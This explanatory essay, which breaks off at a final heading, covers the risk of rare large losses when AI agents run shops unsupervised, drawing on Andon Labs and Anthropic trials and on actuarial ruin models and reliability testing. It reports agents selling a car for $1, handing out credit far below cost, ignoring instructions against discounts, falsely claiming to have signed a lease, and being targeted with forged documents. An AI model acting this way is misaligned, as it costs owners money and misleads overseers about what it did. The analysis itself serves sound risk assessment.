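# Tail losses and the reliability standard for AI agents that run businesses unsupervised

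## What it means for an AI agent to run a business unsupervised

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a payment system or a web browser. Since 2025 a few companies have put agents in charge of small real businesses. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by giving them companies to run, started with a vending machine in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and has since opened a shop and a café that agents also run. Such an agent can make a profit in most weeks and still lose more through one giveaway or mistaken payment than it earned in several months. An owner who wants to leave it unsupervised therefore needs to know how often such losses happen and how large they can get, and a run of profitable weeks is weak evidence about either.

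### What the agent decides

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment. The second definition suits a shop better, because an agent that runs a shop consists of a model plus its instructions, notes, tools and any limits the operator has set, so two shops that use the same model can behave quite differently.

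Feng and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy, which people often conflate. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it grows with the tools an agent has. Autonomy is the extent to which the developers designed the agent to work without its user. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy. In a business, what the agent can reach (the till, the bank account, signing authority) limits how much money one mistake can lose, and how closely people watch the agent affects whether the mistake goes through.

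Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first office shop, where the agent chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder or drop a product, and answered customers. Luna, the agent in Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, controls more. A post in its voice, *On Running a Real Business*, lists the bank account, purchasing, inventory, pricing, hiring and staff schedules, among other things. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the lead agent at the company's café advertised for a barista, screened résumés, held telephone interviews and made the offer.

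Each of these powers can go wrong in a different way. A poor price usually costs a little on every sale. A poor purchase ties up cash in stock that may not sell. A refund pays out money based on a customer's claim. A contract commits money the business may not have yet, a hire brings wages and legal duties, and a transfer to the wrong account can be very hard to recover. Pricing, which otherwise seems the safest of these powers, becomes riskier when the agent takes special orders, because it can then promise goods the shop does not own at a price nobody has checked. One of Andon Labs' vending agents agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

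### Degrees of supervision

Engineers graded machines by how much they leave to people long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote control of undersea equipment, through the levels of driving automation, to the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, notes that most of the systems people call agents are not fully autonomous. Three arrangements cover most of what matters for an agent that runs a business.

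A person may have to approve each action the agent drafts, such as an order, a refund or a reply to a supplier, before it takes effect. Feng and colleagues point out that even a very capable agent has low autonomy under this rule, because autonomy is the designer's choice and does not follow from capability.

The agent may also act by itself while a person steps in when alerted. This is close to the approver level, where the agent turns to its user only when it is stuck or when an action is consequential enough to need approval. This arrangement depends on the alert, which can come from a fixed rule (any payment over $500, say), a second system that watches the first, or the agent itself. Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential. The doubt is serious, because an agent that mistakes a ruinous deal for a good one has no reason to ask about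 it. A second system can miss problems too. To save money, Andon Labs gave its oversight agents only short, overlapping windows of messages to read, and the company acknowledged that in many cases such a monitor cannot verify whether the shop agent is telling the truth.

Finally, the agent may run the business without anyone stepping in. The owner can still read the activity log or the monthly accounts, and the observer level described by Feng and colleagues includes an emergency switch that turns everything off, but the owner learns of a bad transfer only after the money has left.

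The harm an agent's errors do depends on whether a person reviews its decisions before they take effect. Suppose an agent makes 500 decisions a month and gets one in a hundred badly wrong. If a person must approve each decision, the reviewer sees five bad ones a month, and most of them waste only a few minutes. A reviewer who misses one in ten lets a bad decision through about every two months. If nobody reviews them, all five take effect every month. The agent is the same in both cases and would get the same score on any test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable as an autonomous system. According to the paper, programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes because a person reviews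 the code before it takes effect.

Review also catches large errors more reliably than small ones. A tired manager might approve a sandwich priced thirty cents too low, but would be unlikely to approve selling a car for a dollar. Fraud is an exception, because people who forge invoices make them look ordinary to the person checking them.

Approval becomes a weaker check as people get used to an agent, however. Feng and colleagues worry about it turning into "meaningless rubber stamping". New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share is above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns against 5% for beginners, which Anthropic reads as a move from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That may be sensible in programming, where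 people can usually undo a mistake. On Anthropic's wider service for developers, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, though Claude itself classified them and Anthropic could not see what checks its customers add downstream. A business takes more irreversible actions, such as payments, signed agreements and promises to customers.

Unsupervised operation means that the agent's decisions take effect without a person approving them first or routinely rescuing the agent afterwards. A shop that survives because somebody intervenes at the right moment is supervised. In the case of the $1 car, for example, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance only after someone had asked it whether the sale was viable, and it then cancelled the orders.

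Some businesses described as run by AI still rely on people. Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that its agents made all business decisions, but the same document describes a person blocking an outgoing email, staff handling refunds by hand, and regular intervention by its own team. In the later phase of the office shop, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025), the agent still had no payment interface, so that it would always check with a human before buying anything. Lichtenberg's account of the 2026 shop and café mentions no human decision-makers, though Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. Luna, the agent running the shop, wrote in a post that most decisions happen without human input, but that it asks a "Board" of people when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Agents' accounts of their own independence deserve some caution,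 since PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also claimed to have signed the shop's lease, which legally required a human notary.

### Surplus, steady loss and tail loss

A business's operating surplus is what it earns in a period after its ordinary costs and before counting rare large losses. For example, a corner shop that sells $20,000 of goods in a month and spends $18,500 on stock, rent, wages and the agent's running costs has an operating surplus of $1,500.

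A steady loss is money lost a little at a time, through poor pricing, overbuying, low sales or running costs. If the agent prices milk ten cents below cost and the shop sells 600 cartons in a month, it loses $60. The loss appears in every month's accounts, and anyone who reads them can correct the price.

A tail loss is a rare single event that costs a large multiple of the usual monthly surplus. If an agent runs a business with a surplus of $1,500 a month and pays a forged supplier invoice for $12,000, it loses eight months of surplus. The accounts for all the earlier months would still look healthy. Whether a loss counts as a tail loss depends on the size of the business as well as the size of the bill. A $12,000 loss would be negligible for a supermarket chain.

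Frequency is how often a loss happens, and severity is how much it costs when it does. If a café's freezer breaks down about once every five years and spoils $900 of food each time, the loss has a low frequency and a severity of $900. The reserve is the cash a business can lose before it must close, and ruin is the point at which losses have used up the reserve. Anthropic's instructions to its first shop agent warned that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. With $5,000 in the bank, the corner shop would survive several years of selling milk too cheaply, but one forged invoice would ruin it.

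Rabanser and colleagues combine the two quantities using a formula from classical risk analysis. Their safety score is 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation], or one minus the chance that the agent breaks a rule times the average severity of its violations. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average, because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They score severity as 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a grave one. This scale is reasonable for comparing models across tasks, but financial losses have no fixed maximum. The forged invoice costs two hundred times as much as a month of underpriced milk, so a business has to measure severity in dollars or months of surplus. A model that scores well on the three-step scale may still cause a loss large enough to close the shop.

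### Three recurring kinds of tail loss

Agents readily hand over stock, credit or discounts far below cost, usually because a customer asked. During the same promotion that priced a car at $1, Andon Labs' agent agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Anthropic and Andon Labs both attribute this weakness to training models to help the person they are talking to, who in a shop is often the other party to the bargain. The habit can be as harmless as giving away a bag of crisps, and it normally produces steady losses. Without a cap on what the agent can promise, though, it can produce a tail loss at any time.

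Fraud by outsiders differs from other errors because someone is actively trying to cause it. An adversarial customer, one who tries to persuade or trick the agent into a bad deal, can try twenty stories and repeat whichever one works. The usual tools are false authority and false documents. Lichtenberg describes an editor at Fortune who used an AI model to forge a letter on hotel letterhead, with the names of senior staff in it, to make a request look official (the agent refused the request). Because people search for weaknesses in this way, the frequency of fraud depends on who is trying and what they stand to gain, as well as on the agent. A year with little fraud among friendly customers is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would handle a determined thief.

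The remaining kind is bad contracts and payments, where the agent binds the business to terms it should have refused, or sends money to the wrong place or in the wrong amount. This can happen without anyone intending harm. In the office shop, the agents were ready to lock in a price for onions months ahead, a type of contract that United States law has banned since 1958, with only about $260 at stake. The cost of a bad contract may arrive long after the decision, so a month's accounts can show a surplus even though the agent has already agreed to terms that will wipe it out.

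### The two positions

One side of the dispute holds that agents are improving on average, but that rare severe errors still bar them from working alone. Andon Labs took this view in August 2025, when it judged its agents "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". That December, Anthropic reported real improvement but still saw a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one. Rabanser and colleagues make the general argument. They grant that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly reliable, but argue that two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and that a rare grave error, such as a wrong financial transaction, does disproportionate harm. Anthropic's first report also warned that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. Such correlated failures would affect many businesses at once.

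Others argue that severe errors become less common as models improve, and that spending limits contain the rest. Rabanser and colleagues find that the newest models break rules markedly less often. Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, had become more optimistic by June 2026, telling Fortune of the vending business that "I don't actually think humans can do much better". He also says Luna has a better grasp of its cash position than earlier agents had. Loss limits cap what one action or one day can cost, and they must be outside the agent's control because Andon Labs found that agents gave discounts after being explicitly told not to. Those who hold this view also don't expect agents to be perfect. Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that an AI manager need only match human performance at a lower cost in some cases, and human shopkeepers lose money to forged invoices too.

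Both sides can accept the same sales figures. They disagree about whether severe errors become rarer as quickly as ordinary ones, and whether a limit tight enough to prevent ruin leaves the agent enough room to run the business.

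## How rare large losses can undo a steady profit

How rare severe errors must be depends mostly on the business's own accounts, so an owner can work it out before seeing any evidence about agents. In a hypothetical shop that an agent runs unsupervised, revenue is $20,000 a month, the operating surplus is $1,000 a month and the reserve is $6,000. The agent makes 3,000 consequential decisions a month, including those about prices, orders, refunds and payments. Occasionally it makes an error that costs $6,000, such as paying a forged invoice. One such error empties the reserve, which would take six months of surplus to rebuild.

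### The break-even loss rate

The shop earns $12,000 a year before large losses. An average of two $6,000 errors a year would cancel that profit. The agent makes 36,000 decisions a year, so its break-even rate is one such error in 18,000 decisions.

An agent that gets 99.99% of its decisions right still loses money if all its errors are severe. It makes 3.6 errors a year at $6,000 each, and the $21,600 cost turns the shop's $12,000 profit into a $9,600 loss. Most errors are cheap, though. If only one error in a hundred costs $6,000, the shop breaks even with one error every 180 decisions, ignoring the cost of the cheap ones. The break-even rate also depends on which decisions are counted. Perhaps only 100 of the 3,000 monthly decisions could lose $6,000, and the rest are chocolate bar prices and replies to customers. The shop then breaks even with one $6,000 error in every 600 of the riskier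 decisions. In every case it breaks even at two $6,000 errors a year, so a yearly limit is a safer way to state the standard than an error rate per decision.

An owner can easily miss that an agent is at break-even. Such an agent has a 37% chance of getting through six months without a severe error, and the owner would then see $6,000 of profit from an agent whose true average profit is zero. (How long a clean record has to be before it means much is a separate calculation.)

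### The chance of any loss at all

If the owner withdraws the surplus each month to live on, the reserve stays at $6,000 and a single error closes the shop. She then cares less about the average than about whether the error happens at all. Suppose she will accept a 5% chance of it in a year.

Let p be the chance that any one decision goes severely wrong, and assume that decisions go wrong independently. The chance that a year of 36,000 decisions has no severe errors is (1 − p)^36,000. For that to equal 95%, p must be about 0.0000014, or one severe error in 700,000 decisions. That is about 0.051 severe errors a year, or one every nineteen or twenty years. The Poisson process, the usual model for rare events that arrive at random at a steady average rate, gives the same result. *Risk Theory 2016* (2016) shows that the average wait between events in this process is 1/λ, where λ is the average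 number of events a year. The chance of a year with no events is e^(−λ), which is 95% when λ = 0.051.

The 5% standard, which keeps the yearly chance of any error under 5%, is about 39 times as strict as break-even. Break-even allows two errors a year because a year's surplus pays for two, while the 5% standard allows one in about nineteen and a half years. The break-even rate depends on the size of the loss, but the 5% rate does not. If the error cost $600, break-even would be twenty errors a year, and the 5% standard would still allow only 0.051 errors a year. That limit makes sense for errors that can close the business, but nobody should hold an agent to it for a $600 error, which the shop earns back in eighteen days.

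At the strict rate, errors cost the shop only $308 a year on average, under 3% of its surplus, so an owner looking only at average cost would see no reason to insist on that rate. The standard also doesn't keep the shop safe for long, because a 5% risk each year adds up to a 40% risk over ten years.

### The chance of eventual ruin

A more patient owner leaves the surplus in the business. The reserve then grows in quiet months, and losses of various sizes eat into it. Insurance mathematicians have had a model of this situation since 1903, when the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced it. Harald Cramér republished the work in the 1930s, and it now carries both names. The Cramér-Lundberg model tracks the cash an insurer holds as premiums come in steadily and claims go out at random. For the shop, the operating surplus takes the place of the premiums and the agent's large errors take the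 place of the claims:

U(t) = u + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N(t))

- U(t) is the shop's cash after t years.
- u is the reserve at the start, here $6,000.
- c is yearly income before large losses, here $12,000.
- N(t) is the number of large losses in the first t years. They follow a Poisson process with an average of λ losses a year.
- X₁, X₂ and so on are the sizes of the losses, which are independent of each other and have an average of m dollars.
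- θ, the safety loading, is the margin by which income exceeds average losses. It satisfies c = (1 + θ)λm.
- ψ(u) is the probability of ruin, meaning the chance that U(t) ever drops below zero if the shop starts with u.

Chen (2024), in *M11 Ruin probability and reinsurance*, a set of university lecture notes, derives an exact answer for losses whose sizes follow an exponential distribution. Under that distribution small losses are common and large ones thin out quickly. With an average of $6,000, about 63% of losses are smaller than the average and about 5% are larger than $18,000. The ruin probability is

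ψ(u) = 1/(1 + θ) × exp(−θu / ((1 + θ)m))

Suppose the shop suffers one loss a year, half the break-even rate. Losses average $6,000 a year against income of $12,000, so θ = 1 and the shop gains $500 a month on average. Its ruin probability is ½ × e^(−0.5), or about 30%. Ruin is most likely at the start, before quiet months have built up cash. *Alarm System for Insurance Companies* (2010) gives a related formula for the chance of ruin within a set time, which for this shop is about 18% in the first year and 26% within three years.

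The chance of eventual ruin at other reserves and loss rates, with the average loss still at $6,000, is as follows:

| Starting reserve | One loss in two years | One loss a year | Three losses in two years | Two losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 12% | 30% | 58% | 100% |
| $12,000 | 5.6% | 18% | 45% | 100% |
| $24,000 | 1.2% | 6.8% | 28% | 100% |
| $48,000 | 0.06% | 0.9% | 10% | 100% |

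At one loss a year, each extra $8,300 of reserve halves the chance of ruin. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a reserve of about $27,600, more than two years of operating surplus. At two losses a year, the shop only breaks even on average. Its cash then has no upward trend, so if the agent runs for long enough, the shop is certain to run out of money, however large its reserve.

Average cost alone is a poor measure of this danger. A shop with sixty losses a year averaging $100 also loses $6,000 a year, but its chance of ruin under the same formula is practically zero. Rabanser and colleagues' safety score multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity, so the two shops would get the same score if severity were measured in dollars.

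The model assumes that the owner never reacts, but a real owner would probably replace or restrict the agent after the first forged invoice. That would not always save the shop, because there is a 12% chance that the first loss alone exceeds all the cash the shop has by then.

### Heavy-tailed losses

The spread of loss sizes matters as well as their average. If every loss were exactly $6,000, the shop with one loss a year would face eventual ruin with a probability of about 18% instead of 30%. Some kinds of loss vary far more than the exponential distribution allows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a loss exceeding a given amount falls slowly as the amount grows. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) uses an exact version of this idea, in which the chance that two losses together exceed an amount approaches twice the chance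 that one of them does as the amount grows. So when the total is disastrous, nearly all of it usually comes from one loss.

Under light tails, extra cash buys safety at an exponential rate. Chen proves that ψ(u) is at most e^(−Ru), where R, the adjustment coefficient, is a number that depends on the safety loading and the loss sizes (for the shop it is 1/12,000 per dollar). Heavy-tailed losses have no such R. For them, when the reserve is large, the ruin probability is roughly

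ψ(u) ≈ λ/(c − λm) × the integral of P(X > z) from z = u upwards

where P(X > z) is the chance that a loss exceeds z dollars. The integral counts only losses larger than the reserve, and if those thin out slowly, so does the chance of ruin.

The Pareto distribution is the standard example, with P(X > x) = (b/(b + x))^a, where a smaller a means a heavier tail. If the shop has one Pareto loss a year with a = 1.5 and b = $3,000, the average loss is still $6,000. With a reserve of $240,000, forty times what the shop has, the formula gives a chance of ruin of about 11%, compared with about one in a billion for exponential losses. *A characterization of ruin-inducing probability measures in a renewal risk model* (2026) computes ruin probabilities in a related model for several values of a. At the largest reserve it compares, ruin is about 31 times as likely with a = 1.5 as with a = 2.5.

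Heavy tails also make past losses misleading. Under the Pareto distribution above, half of all losses are below $1,800 and 81% are below the $6,000 average. About 1% of losses exceed $60,000, and these account for nearly a third of the total cost. At one loss a year, a loss of that size occurs about once a century. An owner who has never seen one will put the average loss at about $4,100 and the break-even rate at nearly three losses a year, when the true rate is two. Even years of accurate records will not correct the estimate if they include no loss of that size.

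Nobody has measured whether the losses of AI agents are heavy-tailed. The broadest evidence comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents. Its lead author works for a company that offers such insurance. The report compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and finds that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Trout and colleagues also think the worst single losses are growing. Their examples range from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a lawsuit in which a solar company blames false statements from Google's AI search for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They call the incident data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the evidence on the size of losses is weaker still because it consists of a handful of lawsuits. They conclude only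 that losses could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control them.

Making large errors less often does not reduce the risk of ruin if the errors grow in proportion. Suppose the invented shop's agent improves so that it makes one large error every two years instead of every year, but the owner trusts it with bigger contracts and the average error doubles to $12,000. The average yearly cost stays the same, but the chance of eventual ruin, with exponentially distributed losses and a $6,000 reserve, rises from 30% to 39%.

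If a is 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has an infinite average, so there is no break-even rate to calculate. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) cites real data that fit such a distribution, including operational losses. A shop can lose only what its agent is able to spend, sign or promise, but if the agent has no loss limit, losses may follow such a distribution up to a very high ceiling.

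### Growth that compounds

In the Cramér-Lundberg model, losses stay the same size however rich the shop becomes. But many businesses reinvest what they earn, and the agent's authority grows with them, so an error destroys a share of the capital. Suppose capital grows by 20% in a good year, and in one year out of ten an error destroys 90% of it. Average growth is then 9% a year (0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.09). But after nine good years and one bad one, the capital has shrunk by almost half, or about 6% a year. Recovering from a 90% loss requires tenfold growth, which takes more than twelve good years, and a bad year comes about once every ten years.

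The average stays high because of a few lucky owners who go a long time without a bad year. John Kelly worked out in 1956 how to bet when gains and losses compound like this. *Portfolio Optimization for Binary Options Based on Relative Entropy* starts, as he did, with a gambler who stakes a fraction w of a bankroll P₀ on each even-money bet. After S wins and F losses, the bankroll is P₀(1 + w)^S(1 − w)^F. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains that it grows fastest in the long run when w is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning. With a coin that wins 60% of the time, the best stake is 20% of the bankroll, which then grows by about 2% a toss in the long run. Staking half the bankroll raises the average gain from 4% a toss to 10%, but the bankroll shrinks by about 3% a toss in the long run. For a shop, the stake corresponds to the share of its capital that one decision by the agent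 can put at risk, so a good agent with too much authority can shrink a business that it would have grown with less.

The physicist Ole Peters has built a wider theory on this. A process is ergodic if its average over many copies equals the average of one copy over a long time. Compounding wealth isn't ergodic, and *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) describes a gamble in which the expected value rises by 5% a round while nearly every gambler loses about 5% a round in the long run. Peters and his collaborators hold that decision makers should maximise the growth rate of their own wealth over time, and that economists go wrong by averaging over outcomes a person will never live through. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that people in an experiment were more cautious when gains and losses compounded than when they added up,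 as Peters's theory predicts.

Economists have criticised Peters's theory harshly. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) objects that Peters never defines the economic question he is answering, and reads the theory as an instruction to maximise an investment's growth rate. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, also reject it, and the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) reports their view that the whole body of work rests on elementary errors. The dispute is over whether growth rates should replace the economists' theory of choice, in which people weigh outcomes by how much they value them. The calculation for the shop holds either way. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, from Peters's side, acknowledges that his growth rate is mathematically equivalent to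 Daniel Bernoulli's proposal to value money by its logarithm, so an economist who gives the owner logarithmic preferences will reach the same advice. The critics do have a point that an owner with other preferences could rationally accept a probable decline for a small chance of great wealth, though most people who live off one shop would not.

### An owner with many shops

*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), an early statement of Peters's side, remarks that averaging over outcomes assumes an infinite number of parallel universes. An owner of hundreds of shops comes close to meeting that assumption, because if one shop pays a forged invoice, the others cover the loss. Such an owner may have no reason to care about anything except the average.

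If errors are independent, an agent that makes a severe error every 36,000 decisions is good business for a chain of shops, even though it gives a single shop with a $6,000 reserve a 30% chance of ruin. Suppose 100 copies of the invented shop, each averaging one $6,000 error a year, pool their reserves. Together they earn $1.2 million a year before large losses and lose $600,000 on average. The yearly loss typically varies by about $60,000 either way, and the chain has a losing year only if it suffers more than 200 errors when it expects 100, which practically never happens. Even if loss sizes are exponentially distributed, the pooled reserve of $600,000 makes ruin extremely unlikely. Chen points out that the ruin probability doesn't depend on the error rate λ once the safety loading is fixed, because adding shops only makes the same sequence of gains and losses happen faster. The whole chain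 could therefore hold its chance of ruin to 5% with about $27,600, the same reserve that one shop needs alone.

A single owner can get much the same protection from an insurer. To cover one $6,000 error a year, the insurer has to charge more than $6,000, say $7,500. The shop then keeps $4,500 a year instead of an average of $6,000, but a forged invoice can no longer put it out of business. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing agents this way, by estimating expected losses from records of their actions and using a human reviewer only when the expected loss justifies the cost. That review rule suits owners who are insured or can pool their losses. For an uninsured shop, a review can be worth more than the expected loss it prevents, because it may also keep the shop open.

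Pooling can increase risk, though, when tails are extremely heavy. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that when independent Pareto losses have an infinite average, an equal share of the pool is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount. A larger pool is more likely to contain an enormous loss, and even a hundredth of that is more than one shop would usually lose alone. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) widens the conditions under which this happens. The result requires an infinite average, so it doesn't apply to the shops above or to losses that are capped.

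Correlated failure is a more realistic worry for a chain. Suppose all 100 agents use the same model, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody finds a story that fools the model and uses it on every shop in the same weekend. Each shop also has 0.9 independent errors a year, so the average is still one error per shop and the chain's expected profit is still $600,000. But the shared failure costs $600,000 in a weekend, which is the entire pooled reserve, and the chance of at least one over ten years is 65%. An owner who withdraws the profits is in the same position as the owner with one shop. To bring her yearly risk below 5%, she needs shared failures to happen less than once in about twenty years, during which the chain makes about 70 million decisions.

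Adding shops doesn't average out the losses they share. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve, prove a general version of this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They write each agent's loss as a shared shock plus a private part and study expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst few outcomes. As the number of agents grows, the private parts average out, but the shared shock stays at full size. As the chain adds shops, its average loss per shop in the worst tenth of years tends towards $11,400, against a surplus of $12,000. If all the errors were independent, that figure would shrink towards the ordinary $6,000.

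The theorem establishes that a shared shock can't be diversified away, but not how often such shocks happen. Nagaraj and Lee stress that all their numbers are illustrative and that nobody has yet fitted the model to real incidents. The indirect evidence is mostly about concentration among model providers. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports the view of Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that an insurer may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but can't easily price a failure at a model provider that hits many customers at once. It also reports finding no publicly described insurance product that covers such losses across an insurer's whole customer base. An owner who buys insurance against tail losses may therefore find that the policy excludes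 the correlated ones.

Failures can also spread from agent to agent when shops share tools, passwords or messages. Nagaraj and Lee model this spread with the mathematics of epidemics. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, outbreaks stay small. If each compromises 1.5 others on average, a large outbreak reaches about 58% of the fleet. Using different models in different shops makes it harder for one trick to work everywhere, but Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents that copy one another more under stress can create a common risk even when each runs a different model.

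A fast response is the defence against correlated failure that owners of many shops are most likely to have. The worst case assumes that the thief reaches all 100 shops before anyone notices. If the owner notices the first few bad payments and stops every agent after the tenth, the chain loses $60,000, about eighteen days of its operating surplus. The shared model exposes every shop to the trick, but it also lets the owner protect the other ninety with one correction. A fast response works against a thief who goes from shop to shop over a weekend, but not against a faulty model update that makes all 100 agents send their payments to the wrong account within the same minute.

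## How long a clean record must be to show that large losses are rare

The owner of the invented shop needs to average fewer than two $6,000 errors a year to make money, and fewer than 0.051 a year to keep the yearly chance of closing under 5%. She can only judge her agent's true rate from its record, and severe errors are so rare that good and bad agents usually have the same record. An agent that averages one severe error every two years has a clean year 61% of the time, and an agent with a tenth of that error rate has one 95% of the time. A clean year is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with the safer agent. By contrast, the same year contains thousands of sales, which is enough to estimate her average margin.

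### The rule of three

Suppose an agent goes through n independent trials, each with the same chance p of a severe failure. It gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible is the one at which such a record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. For losses that arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT), and the same step gives a highest plausible rate of about 3/T a year.

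A shop-year is one business operated for one year. The number of clean shop-years needed to rule out a given yearly loss rate is 3 divided by that rate. Ruling out two losses a year therefore takes 1.5 clean shop-years, and showing that the rate is under 0.051 takes about 58. If the record contains one loss, the 3 rises to about 4.7.

| What the owner wants to show | Highest rate allowed | Shop-years with no loss | Shop-years with one loss |
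|---|---|---|---|
| The shop at least breaks even | 2 a year | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Eventual ruin is at most 30% likely, if she leaves the surplus in | 1 a year | 3 | 4.7 |
| Eventual ruin is at most 5% likely, if she leaves the surplus in | 0.24 a year | 12 | 20 |
| A loss in any one year is at most 5% likely | 0.051 a year | 58 | 92 |

(The two middle rows use the Cramér-Lundberg formula with a $6,000 reserve and exponentially distributed losses averaging $6,000.)

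The 95% means that an agent exactly at the limit has a one-in-twenty chance of passing. If an owner tries five such agents, which only break even, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. Good agents also often fail. An agent that averages one loss a year earns the shop $6,000 a year, but it has only a 22% chance of going 18 months without a loss. To have a 90% chance of passing the 58-year test, an agent would need a true rate of about one loss in 550 years, which is far lower than the standard requires.

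The approximation is inaccurate when n is small. Andon Labs runs each model five times in Vending-Bench, its simulated vending business. For five clean runs, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. A model that failed badly in 45% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of producing five clean ones.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this problem decades ago in software for aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that civil aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They consider an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a program run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the odds are even that it will last as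 long again. Even odds of a billion more hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free operation first, or about 114,000 years.

For the shop, that formula gives a 60% chance of another clean year after 18 clean months, and a 95% chance after 19 clean years. The 19-year figure is far lower than the 58 years in the table because it averages over every loss rate that the record leaves open, while 58 years is the time needed to rule out a loss rate above the owner's limit. After 19 clean years, the true rate could still be 0.16 losses a year, three times that limit.

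Prior beliefs can shorten the clean record needed, but only if they are very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. She essentially has to believe in those odds before the test starts.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long testing would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli also examined whether fixing bugs during testing shortens the wait. They took six programs from an earlier experiment, fitted a trend to the fall in failure rates as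 bugs were removed, and extended it. By that trend, one program would need 23 bugs removed, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Programmers tend to find and fix frequent faults first, so the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. This is a reason to expect an agent's average results to improve faster than its rate of rare errors. The analogy is loose, though, because training a new model changes far more than a bug fix does.

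*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the exact form of the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. By 2020, Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

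Showing that a machine beats people is harder than showing that it meets a fixed limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. If a human manager makes one $6,000 error a year, the same formula requires about 124 shop-years to demonstrate that an agent makes 20% fewer. The formula also treats the human rate as known, but few shop owners know how often their managers make such errors. In trades where people fail often, an agent may not need to be as reliable to beat them. Littlewood and Strigini note that surgeons make enough mistakes for a moderately dependable robot to reduce the risk.

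The shop's standard is much easier to meet than the aircraft one. It allows 0.051 losses a year, or about six per million hours, which is nearly 6,000 times the rate allowed for aircraft. Butler and Finelli would class this as moderate reliability. A company with a few hundred shops could collect 58 shop-years of records in months, but the owner of one shop would need 58 years.

### What restarts or distorts the count

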